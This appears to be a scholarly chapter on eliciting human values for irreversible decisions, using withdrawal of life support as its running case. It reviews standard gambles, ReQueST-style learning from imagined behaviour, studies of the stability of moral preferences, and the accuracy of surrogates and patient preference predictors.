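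Human feedback is least able to supply the value *w*. Practice on other patients could show whether a system predicts how they rate their lives after an injury, but only if they can give ratings, and patients in the impaired state may be unable to.

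## Asking people to judge situations they have not faced

The system cannot learn *w*, the value of surviving in the impaired state, by practicing on other patients, so its builders have to ask people about it. Elicitation is a structured way of asking. For irreversible decisions, it mostly uses hypothetical choices, in which people say what they would choose in a described situation without living with the result.

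The unconscious patient in the running case cannot answer questions, so answers have to come from what the patient said earlier or from other people. Working out the patient's own view from these sources is a further problem. For now, we assume that somebody can answer and consider what to ask them.

### Three ways of asking

The most common procedure is the pairwise comparison, in which people see two options and choose one. Researchers then look for weights that explain the choices. Suppose somebody's choices about which of two patients should get a kidney fit a weight of 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each dependent child. One child counts for as much as five years of life. If two patients differ only in that one would gain 20 more years, that patient scores 2 points higher, and the usual formula predicts that this person would choose that patient about 88 percent of the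 time.

Comparisons are easy to answer, but, as with the raters who compared simulated outcomes, a bare choice shows which option is better and not by how much. A trade-off question recovers the missing size by varying one quantity until the person finds the options equally good. Health economists use a version called the standard gamble. For the running case, it would ask for the smallest chance of recovery, *p*, at which the person would want treatment rather than death, if the alternative to recovery is the impaired state. At that chance the two options are worth the same:

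*p* × 100 + (1 − *p*) × *w* = 0, which gives *w* = −100*p* / (1 − *p*)

| Smallest acceptable chance of recovery | Implied *w* | Better choice if the real chance is 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | −11 | Continue |
| 20 percent | −25 | Either |
| 30 percent | −43 | Withdraw |
| 50 percent | −100 | Withdraw |

Most people find it hard to name such a number, but the decision depends only on whether *w* is above or below −25. A builder can therefore ask about that turning point directly: "Would you want treatment that gave you a 20 percent chance of recovery and an 80 percent chance of the impaired state?"

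This is much easier to answer, but the answer depends on the 20 percent chance of recovery. If specialists later lower that chance to 10 percent, the turning point moves from −25 to −11. Someone who refused treatment at 20 percent would still refuse it, but someone who accepted it might accept or refuse at 10 percent. It is worth asking about a few chances of recovery while the person is there.

A person may also refuse the gamble because they dislike gambling rather than because they dislike the impaired state. A question about time avoids this problem. Would you prefer to die now, or to live four years in the impaired state followed by one year of recovered life? If every year counts equally, the two options are equally good when 4*w* + 100 = 0, which again gives *w* = −25. A person with a settled *w* should give matching answers to both questions.

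Software can also choose the questions through active learning, in which a program picks the comparison that would add the most information to the answers so far. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people who simplify their moral rule after a few comparisons, make it more complex, or change it entirely. It also simulated programs that assume the wrong kind of rule. It concludes that developers need to understand the particular moral decision before relying on the method.

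Li (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, used language models to interview people about topics including moral reasoning, with open-ended questions and invented edge cases. The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote unaided, and people said the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated. This is useful when people face a new situation, but raising new considerations may also change their answers.

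### Learning from imagined behaviour

A system that acts in many situations needs judgements about far more cases than anyone could list by hand. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), a method that generates the cases.

The trolley problem illustrates why a reward model can require people's judgments of situations they have not faced. A train conductor can let a train continue towards some people or divert it towards others. In most situations the conductor meets, one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. Someone who wants to save the most lives and someone who objects to diverting harm onto anyone would then make the same choice, so a reward model trained only on these situations can't distinguish between them. The training data must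 also include the rare case in which the current track has more people but the other track also has some.

ReQueST starts from recordings of behaviour and trains a simulator to predict what follows each action. A search program then uses the simulator to find short sequences worth showing to a person, who labels each step good, unsafe or neutral. Several reward models are trained on the labels, and the search repeats. Once the person is satisfied with the reward models, an agent uses them and the simulator to plan its actions in the real environment.

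The search looks for four kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour shown to the person | Reason for showing it |
|---|---|
| The reward models disagree about it most | The answer is likely to change them |
| It has the highest predicted reward | It exposes bad behaviour that the models score as good |
| It has the lowest predicted reward | It adds examples of danger, which ordinary recordings rarely contain |
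| It is least like anything already labelled | It fills gaps early on, when disagreement is a poor guide |

Another ReQueST setting controls how realistic the invented sequences must be. In a car-racing game, ReQueST worked best when it showed only sequences that were possible according to the simulator. In a simple navigation task, it needed to show impossible ones, such as the agent jumping to a distant corner. This is a problem for novel decisions, where the most informative cases differ greatly from the recordings. The simulator is least reliable in those cases, and people may not understand what they are looking at.

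In the navigation task, the agent started in one corner of a square, far from a trap, during training and in the opposite corner, close to the trap, during the test. The reward models learned to recognise every unsafe position although the agent visited none while they were learning, and the final agent never fell into the trap. In competing methods, people judged only behaviour that the agent had tried in training. Those methods learned to recognise none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

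Two conditions made this easier. The recordings for the simulator came from random movement, which could itself be unsafe in other environments. The "user" was a program that applied the true rule, so every label was correct. ReQueST can pass on knowledge of a danger without an accident, but only if someone already has that knowledge.

### Tests with people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the program with people. The agent collected apples in a three-dimensional arena without walls, where falling off the edge counted as unsafe. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide recordings. Judging the imagined clips took only 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how good or bad each moment was.

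Training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and the contractors caused all of them while exploring. The standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. But it then ate all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two.

The researchers also deleted every recording that contained a fall and repeated the procedure. The new agent was about as safe as the first, so it had learned to avoid an accident that was not in its data. This is the best evidence that judgements of imagined cases can replace experience of a disaster. The result depended on the contractors recognising the danger and having an area close to the edge that they could mark as bad.

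Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers have no such area. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor passes from safe to unsafe the instant it opens its gripper. They suggest practicing with plastic cups and hoping the lesson carries over. Withdrawing life support is more like the porcelain cup than the cliff, and there is no harmless version of it to practice on.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) made the method faster. ReQueST's search took over three minutes to produce one 50-step clip in the paper's car-racing game. In the new version, a person plays the game inside the simulator for about five minutes, both driving properly and crashing on purpose. The person then compares pairs of clips and says whether safety was the reason for each choice. On a scale where 0.5 means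 indifference, a choice made for safety counts as 1 and one made for another reason counts as 0.75.

After 500 comparisons, which took about an hour, the car left the road less often than cars trained without reasons, but it also covered less of the track. Corrupting 60 percent of the answers about pairs of safe clips did little harm. Wrong answers about clips that showed danger did much more harm. The car was somewhat robust to error rates of up to 10 percent in these answers, but it failed above 15 percent.

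The same experiments show how an imagined case can mislead in unfamiliar surroundings. The car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the grass or the road, but much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned to score grey as good and green as bad.

Asking people more questions does not make a poor simulator more accurate. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) study systems that learn only from past records and people's comparisons, with intensive care as a motivating example. They prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one when people compare recorded cases. Part of the limit comes from errors about people's values, and it shrinks as people answer more questions. The rest comes from errors in predicting what actions lead to, and it shrinks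 only with more records. This second part is larger when the records rarely contain what the best policy would do. Their own method asks about simulated cases and needs fewer questions, but its guarantee still depends on the records.

Simulators have improved much since then. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses a video model to predict how robots would behave in scenes with added hazards, and reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour with real objects. Compared with more than 1,600 real trials, the simulator ranked robot policies well but underestimated how often they succeeded. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) also replaced the human judge with a model that interprets video, and its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with real-world tests. Both teams could measure their simulators' accuracy because a robot can attempt the task, but for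 the coma patient there is no real trial to compare with the imagined one.

### The same question on another day

All these methods rely on a person's answer reflecting something stable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and their features shuffled so that participants would be less likely to notice the repetition.

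The researchers ran the experiment twice, recruiting 30 people for one study and 82 for the other. They analysed only the people who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 and 52 respectively. An answer counted as unstable if it differed from the one that person gave most often.

In easy cases, people gave their usual answer about 99 percent of the time. In controversial cases, an average of around 10 to 18 percent of answers were unstable, according to the study's abstract (its discussion gives 10 to 15 percent). Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly consistent. These rates understate how often two surveys would disagree. If 15 percent of a person's answers depart from their usual answer, and do so independently, two of that person's answers to the same case will differ 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5 percent of the time.

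Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because people took longer over their unstable answers than their stable ones. They wavered mostly when their other choices suggested that they valued the two patients about equally. Unfortunately, close cases are also the most informative about where somebody draws the line. In the running case, a person whose *w* is −90 would probably refuse the 20 percent gamble every time, while a person whose *w* is close to −25 might change their mind from day to day. (The 15 percent of wrong answers that defeated the driving system looks worryingly similar to these rates, but those errors concerned clear danger, about which people are much steadier.)

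A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same thing. Among 404 people who completed three to five sessions, between 6 and 20 percent of answers to a repeated case were unstable on average. Models trained to predict the least stable people from their own choices were also less accurate, by up to 16 percentage points, than those for the most stable group.

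Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a system should ignore their later answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should prefer those answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell which from choices alone. Asking people for their reasons would help.

Both studies used members of the public who had nothing at stake. Doctors or kidney patients might be steadier, or less steady.

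### What repetition can and cannot fix

If stray answers are independent, asking several times and taking the majority removes most of them. Suppose a person gives a stray answer with probability 0.15. The majority of five answers is wrong if three, four or five of them are stray:

10 × 0.15³ × 0.85² + 5 × 0.15⁴ × 0.85 + 0.15⁵ ≈ 0.027

Five answers reduce the error from 15 percent to about 2.7 percent. But the 15 percent is an average, and error rates may differ widely between people. Repetition also helps much less when someone is close to indifferent.

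| Number of answers | Majority wrong if 15 percent are stray | Majority wrong if 45 percent are stray |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 percent | 45 percent |
| 3 | 6.1 percent | 42.5 percent |
| 5 | 2.7 percent | 40.7 percent |
| 9 | 0.6 percent | 37.9 percent |

The person in the last column has still told us something useful. If they really are almost indifferent, the wrong choice is only slightly worse than the right one by their own values.

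Taking the majority of a person's answers filters out stray ones, and the calculation assumes that the person's usual answer is right. Suppose instead that the questionnaire describes the impaired state only by what the patient would lose, and that this pushes people to the wrong side of −25 in 85 percent of their answers. The majority of five answers is then wrong 97.3 percent of the time, which is more often than a single answer, even though it is more convincing.

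Some evidence suggests that inconsistent answers lean one way. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI are. The less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and excluding the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whatever they think. The result is still a good reason not to assume that errors cancel out.

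### Preferences that the question creates

Noise and bias are both departures from a true answer. A deeper objection is that many questions have no true answer until somebody asks them.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found the classic evidence that people's preferences depend on how they are asked. They studied choices between two bets, one offering a large chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, though both answers should reflect the same preference. Slovic's paper *The Construction of Preference* concludes that people often construct preferences while answering instead of recalling ones they already hold. A 2006 book of the same title, edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, examines in what sense preferences exist if different procedures rank the same options differently.

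Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this problem affects the ratings used in RLHF. One rater scored the same exchange, a greeting and a polite reply, 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who have no view from people who form one only when asked. A score for a greeting probably reflects no view. A judgement of whether an AI's neutral answer about a celebrity is balanced or evasive reflects real considerations, but it depends on which of them come to mind.

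The objection is right about many answers, but not equally about all of them. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves accept that some preferences are real, and say that these last over time, survive rewording, fit a person's related views and predict what the person does. Answers to the easy kidney cases are at least stable over time. A constructed preference need not be arbitrary either. A good procedure can give people accurate information, more than one description of the situation and a few days to think while they construct an answer.

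A builder can also check whether the choice of question changes the decision. Suppose that the gamble question puts somebody's *w* at −70 and the question about years puts it at −40. Both numbers favour withdrawal. If the questions gave −35 and −15, only the first would favour withdrawal, so the choice of question would settle whether the patient lived. Measuring either number more precisely would not help. The builder should report that this person has no settled view on the point that decides the case, which can be discovered only by asking more than one kind of question.

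### Experiences that change the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul's vampire example illustrates a different difficulty, which is that even firm and consistent preferences about an experience may change once a person has had it. Paul calls such experiences transformative, and surviving with severe brain damage is a strong candidate. A person who rates the impaired state at −60 now might rate it quite differently after living in it for a year.

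Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, offers a reply within ordinary decision theory. If you don't know how much you will value an outcome, you can treat that value as one more uncertain quantity and use other people's experience to estimate it. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the patient would adapt and rate the impaired state at −5, and a 40 percent chance that the rating would stay at −60. The average is

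0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × (−60) = −27

which is slightly below −25 and favours withdrawal. At a 70 percent chance of adapting, the average is −21.5 and favours continuing.

This deals with not knowing one's future values, but it assumes that the decision should be based on them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew argues that a person should give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose the patient's present self rates the impaired state at −60 and the adapted self would rate it at +10. Equal weights give −25, which is exactly the break-even value, so the decision depends on whether the future self should get more or less than half the weight.

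Pettigrew's proposal usefully makes the disagreement precise, but no survey can supply the weights, a difficulty that also arises in combining rival moral views. The proposal also requires a common scale for comparing the two selves' ratings. Ending life support is more complicated because the adapted self will exist only if treatment continues. It seems odd to count that self's rating when deciding whether it should exist, but if we ignore it, a patient's later adaptation to a disability could never be a reason to continue treatment.

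Paul's argument is strongest against a builder who treats one healthy person's rating of the impaired state as final. It has less force if the builder checks how far that rating would have to move to change the decision. If a patient rates the state at −60 and people who live with something similar rate it between −50 and −30, the transformation doesn't change the choice.

### Stated choices and real ones

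How closely people's answers match what they would really do depends heavily on the kind of choice. Economists have studied this most for payments, comparing what some people say they would pay for something with what others actually pay. In a 2005 meta-analysis of 28 such studies, James Murphy and colleagues found that the median hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one, though a few studies found much larger gaps. That overstatement is moderate, and a researcher who knows about it can partly correct for it.

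People's predictions of their own moral choices are harder to correct. In 2018 the psychologists Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets gave people a real version of the trolley problem. Participants could let five mice receive an electric shock or press a button to shock a different mouse instead. They didn't know that the shocks were fake. People who only imagined the situation were about twice as likely to choose not to press the button. A person's answers to the usual written dilemmas also did not predict what that person did with the mice, so a researcher could not correct the error by adjusting everyone's answers by the same amount.

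Real choices are not always a better guide than hypothetical ones. Slovic and Lichtenstein repeated their betting experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers used their own money, and found the same reversals. A family deciding at a bedside is making a real choice, but they are exhausted and afraid, and a calmer answer given years earlier may be closer to what the patient values. When a real choice and a hypothetical answer differ, at least one is unreliable, but the difference doesn't show which.

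The most relevant comparison for *w* is between imagining a condition and living in it. Patients with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many communicate only by moving their eyes. Healthy people tend to assume such a life would be terrible. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed members of a French patients' association in 2011, and 47 of the 65 patients who rated their well-being said they were happy. The questionnaire went to 168 people, so the unhappiest may not have replied. Even so, the result casts doubt on a healthy person's confident −60 for that condition. It transfers poorly to the coma patient, because locked-in patients keep their understanding and can report how they feel.

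## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

Someone has to work out which treatment the coma patient in the running case would have chosen, and for nearly twenty years researchers have proposed software to help. This software, called a patient preference predictor, estimates which treatment a patient would choose if they could still decide. It is meant to learn one person's values for a decision that the person will probably never be able to score.

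### How often families are right

When an adult can no longer decide, doctors in many countries turn to a surrogate, usually a partner or close relative. The surrogate is supposed to use *substituted judgement*, choosing what the patient would have chosen even if the surrogate would prefer something else. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided in the circumstances and a moral claim that this decision should be followed. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

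An unconscious patient can't confirm a surrogate's answer, so researchers test surrogates on patients who can still speak. They describe a situation to the patient, ask what treatment the patient would want, and separately ask the surrogate to predict the reply. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and found that surrogates were correct about 68 percent of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that accuracy in this review was 79 percent for treatment in the patient's current health and 58 percent for scenarios involving dementia. A coma patient's case is closer to the dementia scenarios, because the surrogate has to predict how the patient would feel about living with a damaged mind.

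Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that surrogates chosen by patients predicted their wishes no more accurately than next of kin did, and that discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy either. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with considerably higher accuracy.

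Whether 68 percent is good depends on how predictable the answers were. If 90 percent of people want a treatment, a surrogate who knows nothing about the patient can be right 90 percent of the time by always saying yes. A study of 200 pairs imagining a stroke, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, includes enough detail to compare surrogates with this kind of guessing in three of its scenarios.

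| Choice the patient faced | Surrogates right | Always naming the patients' commonest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96 percent | 97.5 percent |
| Clot-removal procedure or the drug | 87 percent | 90.5 percent |
| Standard clinical trial or the drug | 74 percent | 78.5 percent |

In all three, the surrogates would have been right more often if they had ignored the particular patient and named the most common choice. They had no way of knowing which choice that was, but a program with survey data could identify it. This is the main reason to think software could predict as well as a relative.

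Relatives also tend to be too confident. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 people aged 50 and over whose partners had answered the same Swiss survey. More than 80 percent felt they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well. On average, they answered 1.9 of three questions about medical treatment correctly. They would have averaged about 2.2 by always giving the most common answer, though part of the gap may come from people who answered "don't know".

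### Predicting from similar people

Shalowitz and colleagues built the earliest predictor from opinion surveys. Its single rule was that people want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise refuse it. The rule used no information about individual patients. On scenarios from the earlier surrogate studies, it was right 78.5 percent of the time, and the surrogates, who had often known the patients for decades, were right 78.4 percent of the time. Both figures are above 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

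The running case shows how crude the rule is. The patient's 20 percent chance of recovery is well above 1 percent, so the rule predicts that the patient wants treatment. By the standard gamble formula, someone who accepts treatment for a 1 percent chance of recovery rates the impaired state at about −1 or higher, but this patient rates it at −40. Many of the test scenarios also described the outlook in words, and for those the rule predicted refusal whenever the words were discouraging. It would therefore predict that the same patient wants treatment if the doctor says "20 percent" and refuses it if the doctor says "unlikely".

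In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey a large population about hypothetical treatments and record each person's age, religion, education, health, attitudes and relevant experiences. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with given characteristics would want. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the prediction. It could inform the discussion between doctors and family, serve as a default that the family can overrule by objecting, or serve as a strong default that can be overruled only for a compelling reason.

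In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues describe the first such predictor built with machine learning. They used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more detail about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6 percent.

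Meier and colleagues found that 63.3 percent of their sample, from the same Swiss survey, wanted resuscitation. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023), a separate analysis of that survey, put the share at 65.2 percent. A program that always answered yes would be right about 63 to 65 percent of the time. The samples are not identical, so the comparison is approximate, but the best model seems to make only 15 to 20 percent fewer mistakes than that program. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than a score of 70.6 suggests to someone who assumes that guessing scores 50.

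Another survey question, closer to the coma patient's case, was whether people would want to forgo all life-prolonging measures if an accident, stroke or heart attack left them unable to make decisions and doctors thought they were unlikely to regain that ability. In the couples sample, 94.6 percent said they would. A program that always answered "stop" would be right that often, but it would be wrong about every patient who wanted to continue.

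### Predicting from one person's own words

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A population-based predictor could predict what most young women like her would choose, but that doesn't settle the family's disagreement about S herself.

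Earp and colleagues propose the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, a language model that would be fine-tuned (trained further) on a smaller collection of material about one person. Doctors and relatives could question this "digital psychological twin" about a specific treatment. It would also estimate how strongly the patient held a preference and how much say the patient would have wanted the family to have.

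They describe five versions, which differ in their training material:

- the person's own writing and recorded choices, such as emails and past treatment decisions
- answers the person gave in advance to questions about hypothetical treatment
- the person's choices in a series of trade-offs, perhaps presented as a game
- what relatives say about the patient, usually after the patient can no longer speak
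- any of these, added to a model that has already learned from population data

Rid and Wendler co-wrote the proposal but do not think it replaces their own population-based predictor, which could still serve patients for whom there is too little personal data or too little time.

A P4 should have to predict more accurately than the surrogate, a survey model, and always guessing the most common answer, because a personalised predictor is much harder to build than a survey model. According to the proposal, surrogates do only slightly better than chance, so a P4 would need to do only somewhat better than they do to be useful. That standard is too low.

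The evidence that language models can imitate individuals is encouraging but indirect. Supporters and critics of the P4 both cite a study in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave language models transcripts of long interviews. The models reproduced people's survey answers about 85 percent as well as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, which is not the same as being right 85 percent of the time. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, points out that these models could read the transcript while answering, whereas a P4 would have only what it learned in fine-tuning.

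### Training on dilemmas

People rarely write about ventilators in their emails, so old emails are little help in predicting whether a patient would want one. A person who is still well can instead train a predictor by working through dilemmas like those it may have to answer.

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tried this with ACPAgent, a prototype for advance care planning built on GPT-4o. Fifteen people aged 40 or over told it their preferences and went through five resuscitation scenarios, which ranged from a treatable infection, through incurable cancer and a long nursing home stay, to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing. The participants and the system agreed on 86.7 percent of decisions. Six of the fifteen could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them, so for some people the realistic alternative to a predictor is having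 a stranger decide.

The scenarios differed greatly in prognosis, which probably made the answers easier to predict. A fixed rule of "resuscitate in the first two, not in the last three" would agree perfectly with anyone whose wishes depended only on the prognosis. Thiha and colleagues (2026) also trained a predictor using dilemmas, and tested it with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. With so few patients, getting all of one person's answers wrong instead of right would lower the accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

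In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a more controlled test. They generated 50 artificial patients from the real choices of people who had had cancer. In each of 48 questions, an artificial patient chose between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 saw 28 of each patient's answers and predicted the other 20. When the researchers varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five to 64 percent with ten, then levelled off.

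*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a later summary by the same team, is more cautious. It describes the earlier result as predicting average choices from people with similar preferences, and says it remains unclear whether a language model can predict what makes one patient's choices differ from another's. Predicting those differences is the purpose of a personalised predictor.

| Test | People | Accuracy or agreement | Always giving the commonest answer |
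|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and colleagues, resuscitation | 1,811 | Up to 70.6 percent | About 63 to 65 percent |
| Cheng and colleagues, cancer treatment | 50 artificial patients | 70.5 percent | Unknown |
| Thiha and colleagues, dilemmas | 12 pairs | 81.7 percent | Unknown |
| Sim and colleagues, resuscitation | 15 | 86.7 percent | Unknown |

Without the last column, the rows cannot be ranked. The highest figure may simply come from the easiest questions.

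Language models may also be poorly suited to this kind of data. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney. The examples barely improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was right 82.4 percent of the time, so the examples contained useful information for predicting the others. Newer language models may use such examples better, but a builder with data on structured trade-offs should try a simple model first.

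### What a correct answer means here

All of these tests compared predictions with answers from people who could still give them. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to the P4's critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) concede that no method can be checked directly. An incapacitated patient cannot confirm the prediction now, and will never be able to if treatment stops. A patient who recovers can comment, but the illness may have changed what they want.

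The test is still worth running because a predictor that fails for people who can speak will probably also fail for incapacitated patients. Earp and colleagues suggest making it more realistic by studying patients who are about to lose the ability to decide. Researchers could compare predictions from earlier data with what those patients say just before they lose that ability and, if they recover, afterwards.

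People who answer surveys differ from the patients who would need the tool. The Swiss survey covers people over 50, most of them in good health, and S was 26. The resuscitation question was also about a cardiac arrest in the person's current state of health, whereas the coma patient's doctors need to know whether the patient would want to live in an impaired state. Surrogates were about 20 points less accurate on the second kind of question, and a predictor might be too.

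Some of the stated preferences used to check predictions also rest on a factual mistake. In Switzerland, fewer than 8 percent of 70-year-olds who receive resuscitation outside hospital survive to go home. In a 2023 analysis by Meier and colleagues, only 9.3 percent of people put the chance of survival in the lowest range offered, 0 to 25 percent. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjusting for age, health and other differences. A model trained on everyone's answers learns the effect of their optimism about survival as if it were part of what they value.

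This fault is easier to fix than most. In earlier studies, researchers told patients the real odds before asking whether they wanted resuscitation, and most declined. The surveys that supply the training data could include the same information. The most common answer might then change from yes to no, in which case a predictor trained on the old survey would make confident but wrong predictions for a large share of patients.

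Stated wishes also drift, as the repeated kidney choices showed. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, cite research in which only about 70 percent of end-of-life preferences stayed stable over time. If the other 30 percent reverse, whether or not the predictor was right about them, a predictor that scored 70.6 percent on the day of the survey would match later answers only

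0.706 × 0.7 + 0.294 × 0.3 ≈ 0.58

or 58 percent of the time.

Finally, accuracy counts every mistake as equally bad, which the running case shows to be misleading. Suppose a predictor gives a 70 percent chance that the patient would refuse treatment. If so, the patient rates the impaired state at −40 and continuing is worth −12, as before. If the patient would accept treatment, suppose they rate the state at +20, so that continuing is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36. Taking both possibilities together, continuing is worth

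0.7 × (−12) + 0.3 × 36 = +2.4

Continuing treatment has the lower expected loss even though the patient would probably refuse it, because the loss is 36 for wrongly withdrawing treatment and 12 for wrongly continuing it. With these losses, withdrawal is better only if the chance of refusal exceeds 75 percent.

Someone who takes substituted judgement strictly will reject this averaging, because they think the surrogate should make the choice the patient would most likely have made, which is to refuse. A builder doesn't have to settle the dispute, but the two views require different outputs from the program. The strict view requires only a yes or no, while averaging requires a probability and some idea of how strongly the patient would feel either way. The probability must also be well calibrated, meaning that among patients given a 70 percent chance of refusing, about 70 percent would refuse.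 An accuracy figure does not show whether the program is well calibrated.

### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Critics of the population-based predictor argue that it could correctly predict what S would choose and still fail to respect her. If it recommends stopping because most women of her age would want to stop, the recommendation isn't based on her own reasons. Earp and colleagues designed the P4 partly to meet this objection, by drawing on what the patient wrote and did.

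The objection has some merit, but it also applies to families. Surrogates often assume that the patient wants what they themselves would want, and the wishes of S's father reflect her reasons no better than the wishes of other women her age do. The objection is most persuasive against letting any prediction decide alone. S might have wanted her husband to choose, even knowing he could be wrong. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested letting people state in advance whether they prefer a named surrogate or a predictor, which would respect that wish too.

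Families seem to want help without giving up the decision. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had already made such decisions, 21 of whom supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests rather than by guessing the patient's wishes. A major theme was that surrogates should determine how the decision is made. Some worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care.

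A very accurate predictor could make that control hard to keep. In Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues warn that doctors and relatives might feel morally or even legally bound to follow its predictions. Predictors are so far accurate enough to inform the family's discussion, but not nearly accurate enough to justify a strong default, particularly one in favour of withdrawal, which nobody can reverse.

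### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani has another objection to the personalised predictor. If a patient's emails, messages and records contain evidence of what the patient would want, the family should read it directly, because fine-tuning discards when a remark was made, to whom, and whether it was a joke. Without such evidence, the model relies on patterns in the general text it was first trained on. Its answer will still be fluent, perhaps in the patient's own style, and a distressed family cannot tell that it is a guess.

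Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with the date, source and context, sorted into those for and against a treatment. The family and doctors would then judge what the statements mean.

For a patient who left a few clear remarks, retrieval is the better design, because the family can check what it finds and it can return nothing if the patient said nothing relevant. The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is many weak clues or answers to structured trade-offs. Nobody can tell how a person would answer a 21st question just by reading 20 earlier answers, but a fitted model may predict it fairly well, as the kidney choices showed. The prediction then gives the family information they couldn't get by reading the answers, and it is still based on the patient's own judgements.

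Any version that uses a language model may present a general guess as a prediction about this patient. A builder can test for this by asking the same question with the patient's data removed, then with another patient's data in its place. If the answer stays the same, it probably reflects the general model rather than this patient, and the family should know that.

### Asking people in advance

Funer and Hempeler argue that the effort spent on predicting patients' choices would do more good if it went into advance directives, the documents in which people state what treatment they would want. A directive is better evidence than a prediction because the person formed and expressed the preference. Funer and Hempeler also draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that writing a directive is an act of choice, not just evidence of what someone would choose. A directive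 therefore has a different moral standing from a prediction, because ignoring it overrides a decision the person made.

Most supporters of predictors would consult a prediction only when there is no directive or the directive doesn't cover the situation. This happens often, because many people never write a directive and the ones that do get written tend to be vague. Like a survey answer, a directive can also rest on mistaken beliefs about survival.

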